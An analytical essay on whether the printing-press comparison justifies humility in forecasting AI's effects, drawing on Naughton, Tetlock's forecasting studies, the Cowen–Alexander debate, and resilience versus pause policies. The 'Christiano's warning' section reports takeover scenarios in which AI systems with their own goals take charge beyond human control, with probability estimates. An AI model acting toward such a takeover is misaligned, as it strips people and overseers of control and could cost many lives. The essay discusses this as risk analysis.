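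By April 2026 Naughton was calling "cultural technology" "the most realistic framing of the technology" in a column on ten metaphors for AI, and placing it in the tradition of "writing, printing and libraries". Making Science Public's *Is ‘cultural technology’ a metaphor for AI?* (2026) quotes the passage and objects that the phrase isn't a metaphor, because AI is literally both cultural and a technology. If so, Naughton's argument is stronger, since he is comparing two things of the same kind. But the category is very broad. The blogger's guests suggested that it also includes fire and language, and nobody would expect fire, language and libraries to have similar effects. Making Science Public also notes that language has no designer or owner, while AI has both.

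The catalogue comparison suits a chatbot better than an agent, because a catalogue doesn't do the research. Farrell and his colleagues partly answer this objection by also calling AI a social technology, a term they use for markets and bureaucracies, which both process information and act on the world. AI can belong with catalogues, markets and bureaucracies and still be a major invention. Underwood describes language models as another step change in our ability to store and manipulate culture, after language and writing, which could make them more important than printing.

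In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) reach Naughton's conclusion without relying on the printing press comparison. They expect the future to emerge from a collision between complicated, imperfect technologies and complicated, imperfect societies. They think we can't predict the consequences but can "map, study, and think about them as they are happening". They also say the models' output only loosely approximates human reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the models' recent work in mathematics. But their argument about prediction doesn't depend on that claim, and more capable models would make the consequences harder to predict.

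If AI does belong with writing and printing, their history helps forecasters a little. Earlier cultural technologies hurt some of the people who did the work by hand, drew complaints about errors and bad influences, and started fights over who should check the contents. Forecasters could expect the same from AI, and much of it has already happened. But the history doesn't help them predict what people will do with AI once those fights are over.

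### What the comparison leaves vague

Naughton knows that comparisons like this can mislead. In the Jarvis review he calls metaphors "simultaneously useful and flawed", because the likeness that makes a new thing familiar may be superficial in ways that matter. He was discussing the "Gutenberg parenthesis", the idea that the age of print interrupted a longer history of spoken culture. He objects that a parenthesis implies a neat break between what came before and after, when cultural change is gradual. The same objection applies to his own survey, which depends on neat breaks in 1455 and 1993.

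"The printing press" is also a vaguer term than it sounds. The historian Leo Marx pointed out that people in the nineteenth century used "the railway" to mean the engines, track, stations, companies, engineers, and laws that fixed the gauge. "The printing press" similarly covers more than a machine, which is why Drimmer objects to treating it as a lone cause. "AI" covers at least as much. Because both terms are so loose, a writer can find a parallel for almost any outcome, so the comparison rules out very little.

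The printing press comparison is also good marketing. The cover of Naughton's book shows a printing press giving off a wi-fi signal. He tells the Gutenberg story to make Silicon Valley humbler, but Palmer's visitors from Silicon Valley had concluded from it that they were living through the greatest events in five centuries. Both can cite the same history because it shows how important the press was and how little people at the time could foresee its effects, and listeners can take either lesson.

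A narrower comparison, of how the two technologies are financed, is more useful. Palmer, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, explains that the up-front cost of printing bankrupted Gutenberg in the 1450s, as well as his apprentices and the bank that foreclosed on him. The companies building data centres also have to spend enormous sums before they know how much customers will pay. It is therefore reasonable to expect some of them, and some of their lenders, to fail even if AI turns out to be as important as printing. But this similarity doesn't show how AI will affect science, religion or childhood.

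## What humility implies for forecasts and decisions

Even if Naughton is right that nobody in Mainz could have known what printing would do in the long run, and that we are equally ignorant about AI, his Mainz survey supports only modest humility, which means accepting great uncertainty about AI's distant effects while still making narrower forecasts and checking them. Some people conclude that every forecast about AI is worthless because nobody can know its distant effects. The survey doesn't support this sweeping humility, because the pollster asks only about changes to society that took generations.

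### Three kinds of forecast

Forecasts about AI are roughly of three kinds, and each has a counterpart in the fifteenth century.

| Kind of forecast | A question about AI | A similar question in Mainz in 1473 |
|---|---|---|
| What systems will be able to do within a few years | Will AI agents finish month-long software projects alone by 2028? | Will printers bring out more editions in 1475 than in 1470? |
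| The risk of a specified harm | Will an AI system shut down a national power grid by 2030? | Will half the scribes lose their work within twenty years? |
| Effects on society over decades | How will AI change what people mean by an education? | How will printing change what people mean by childhood? |

Naughton's pollster asks only questions like those in the bottom row. A printer who had watched output nearly double in two years could have given a sensible answer to the first question, and Filippo de Strata was already complaining about the harm to scribes. The line between a harm and a social effect isn't always clear. Archbishop Berthold would have called the Church's loss of authority a harm, and he publicly worried about it 32 years before Luther's theses. But he could describe that danger using ideas he already had, and nobody at the time could have described modern science that way.

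### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series organised by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton's message was also chilling.

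With no slowdown, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, podcast interview page, 2026). He puts the chance of an actual takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50% over three years if the AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

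The one-in-three figure is a forecast of what systems will be able to do, and the other two figures are estimates of the risk of a specified harm. None of them depends on knowing what AI will have done to religion or childhood by 2100, so the Mainz survey is not an argument against them.

A critic can still examine the numbers. If the risk were 10% every year, the risk over three years would be

1 − (1 − 0.10)³ ≈ 27%

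To reach 50% over three years after a first year at 10%, the annual risk has to rise to about 25% in each of the next two years. Such a rise makes sense if systems keep getting more capable and control over them doesn't keep up, but this is an extra claim that a critic can ask to see justified. The comparison is rough because the three-year figure assumes that the companies do nothing, and the one-year figure may not.

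Naughton's argument has some force here. No AI has ever taken over a country, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability, and whether one does may depend on things nobody has thought of. But those things could make a takeover either more or less likely, so ignorance is a reason to avoid estimates close to 0% as well as those close to 100%. Someone who thinks 50% is far too high needs a reason specific to AI, such as evidence that the systems will improve more slowly than Christiano expects. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is, even while warning that a takeover could plausibly come within six to twelve months.

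### Naughton's own forecasts

Naughton makes forecasts of all three kinds. In the 2010 essay, which the Mail & Guardian reprinted, he forecast new kinds of internet traffic and discussed a specific harm. Criminals had taken over millions of personal computers and linked them into "botnets", which he thought could conceivably bring down the networks of entire industries or even countries. He reported the fear that such an attack would eventually come and be the internet's version of 9/11.

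Naughton said the internet's disruptiveness was predictable from its design, which has no way to distinguish a welcome invention from an attack. He reasoned from how the internet works to what people would do with it, much as Christiano reasons from how companies train AI systems.

In his longest-range forecast, given in the Edge talk, Naughton expects painful changes in institutions over the next fifty to a hundred years. He takes the argument from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisations. An organisation survives only if it can handle the complexity of its surroundings, and one way to do that is to reduce the complexity, as Henry Ford did by offering one colour of car and universities do by offering a fixed list of courses. Naughton thinks the internet has turned our information environment from something like a desert into a rainforest, and that many institutions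 built for the desert can't cope.

Naughton is making a forecast about society over decades, which the survey is supposed to show nobody can do. He could answer that he is predicting strain, not what will replace the universities. That's fair, but someone in 1473 could have made the same forecast about the Church, and it would have been correct and useful. His forecast's weakness is that it would be hard to prove wrong, since institutions go through painful changes in most centuries.

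### How accuracy changes with distance

The best test of long-range forecasting is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It scored predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions would break away.

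The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared the forecasters with a rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event turned out to happen across the whole list. This rule is hard to beat because it uses frequencies nobody could have known in advance.

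| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: simple rule | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, but even at 25 years the forecasters did better than the rule. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

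Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors also grew about two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trends and found that after a little over fifty years, these forecasts would be no better than saying 50% every time.

The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Most answers were zero, and only three countries on the nuclear list became nuclear powers. A commentary on the data, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the good results came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually gifted forecasters. AI is not changing slowly, so these results probably overstate how well anyone can forecast its effects on society 25 years out. They do refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything that far ahead.

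The study also shows how hard it is to judge forecasts of a single disaster. In 1997 the nuclear experts estimated an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others estimated 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk might have been 5% a year, or a billionth of that. If it was 5%, the world was lucky. Likewise, if November 2029 arrives without a takeover, that won't prove that the 50% in Christiano's warning was wrong. His forecast of what AI will be able to do within a year will be easier to check.

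Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found that very little can be learned from past forecasts of ten years or more, because most were too vague to score, gave no probabilities, or had nothing to be compared with. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was about 4% too high. But a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by then can't be checked, because nobody said what would count as one. The painful changes in institutions that Naughton describes are also too loosely defined to check.

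Muehlhauser also reports results from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting contests on world events. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. The best participants, known as superforecasters, did much better, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. However, a good record over about a year is weak evidence of skill over decades.

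### What to do when nobody knows

In his 1998 RAND paper, James Dewar argued that the unintended effects of printing had mattered more than the intended ones. Copernicus, for example, set out to correct an ancient astronomy text and help reform the calendar, but ended up arguing that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. Dewar expected the same to be true of the internet. He also believed that the countries that regulated printing least had gained most, so he wanted governments to leave the internet unregulated, try many small experiments and watch for surprises.

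Not knowing what the internet will do is a reason to watch for surprises, but not to leave it alone. That advice depends on a claim about which policies work out best over centuries, and Dewar's evidence for it is mixed. He mentions that China's thousands of characters made large-scale printing impractical and that its inks didn't suit metal type, so Chinese printing might have lagged under any government. He called the exercise "speculation of the highest order". Even if he was right about printing, that only shows freedom was worth the risk for a technology that could not have killed everyone.

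The economist Tyler Cowen applied the argument to AI in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He writes that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what changes it would bring, and that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such technologies. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for doom because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

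Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI risk, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Knowing nothing about its purpose wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1%, because the items aren't equally likely and anyone can make the list longer.

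Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. He also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but his own objection to lists applies to this rule. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance, so ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low.

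Cowen called Alexander's reply "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained mainly that Alexander had ignored his point that AI is coming anyway. Cowen had written in his original post that the stable world Americans were used to was ending whatever they did, so the choice was between an upheaval with AI's benefits and one without them. He also thought that a pause would give China the lead, that international cooperation was not a realistic option, and that safety work couldn't get much further until people saw more of the technology.

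Alexander does neglect this side of the argument in his post. But that side makes Cowen's case depend on forecasts about China, diplomacy and American politics over the following years. Someone who is radically agnostic about the medium term has no grounds for confidence in those forecasts, and the history of the printing press doesn't improve them.

A small calculation shows how to act on an uncertain risk. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views of a technology, one on which the chance of a certain harm is 1% and another on which it is 21%:

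0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11%

They should act on 11%. Not knowing which view is right doesn't reduce the risk to zero, or even to 1%. If the harm would cost 100 units and a precaution that fully prevents it costs 5, they should buy the precaution, because it saves 11 units on average.

Uncertainty makes research valuable. If the decision-makers could find out which view was right before deciding, they would skip the precaution if it was the 1% view, for an average loss of 1, and buy it if it was the 21% view, for a cost of 5. That averages 3, compared with 5 for buying the precaution without knowing, so the answer is worth up to 2 units to them. But waiting for the answer can be a mistake. If half the danger comes first, they lose 5.5 on average while they wait and about 2.75 afterwards, for a total of about 8.25, which is more than the 5 they could have paid at the start.

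### Resilience and precaution

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policies that work reasonably well whoever turns out to be right about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, or preparing society to withstand harms and recover from them. Their proposals include rules for reporting accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders, such as software developers who can use AI to find security holes before attackers do. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of those companies could then do enormous damage.

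Reporting harms quickly and repairing the damage suits the kind of ignorance Naughton describes, because nobody needs to have predicted a harm to do either. A society that had done this for printing would have coped better with the surprises. This approach also allows for learning, which was worthwhile in the calculation above.

But resilience requires being able to recover, and a takeover as Christiano defines it leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. People have to act before a harm like that, while they are still unsure. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Patel, Christiano's reason is that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.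 Cowen, by contrast, cites competition with China as a reason to keep going.

Precautions can fail too. Berthold's edict of 1485 didn't prevent the Reformation. The pope had recognised in his order to Cologne a few years earlier that printers could move. A pause that only some companies observe could fail in the same way. A long pause would also delay whatever good AI might do, including for people who will die of diseases it could have helped to cure.

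Narayanan and Kapoor would add that drastic measures against a superintelligence do harm if none is coming, because they concentrate power and weaken the defences needed against ordinary accidents. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would leave time to learn from mistakes. Christiano thinks there may be only a year. If he has even a modest chance of being right, a temporary pause with a clear condition for ending it looks like the less harmful mistake, provided that the leading companies can all be held to it. Much of the resilience programme could go ahead in the meantime.
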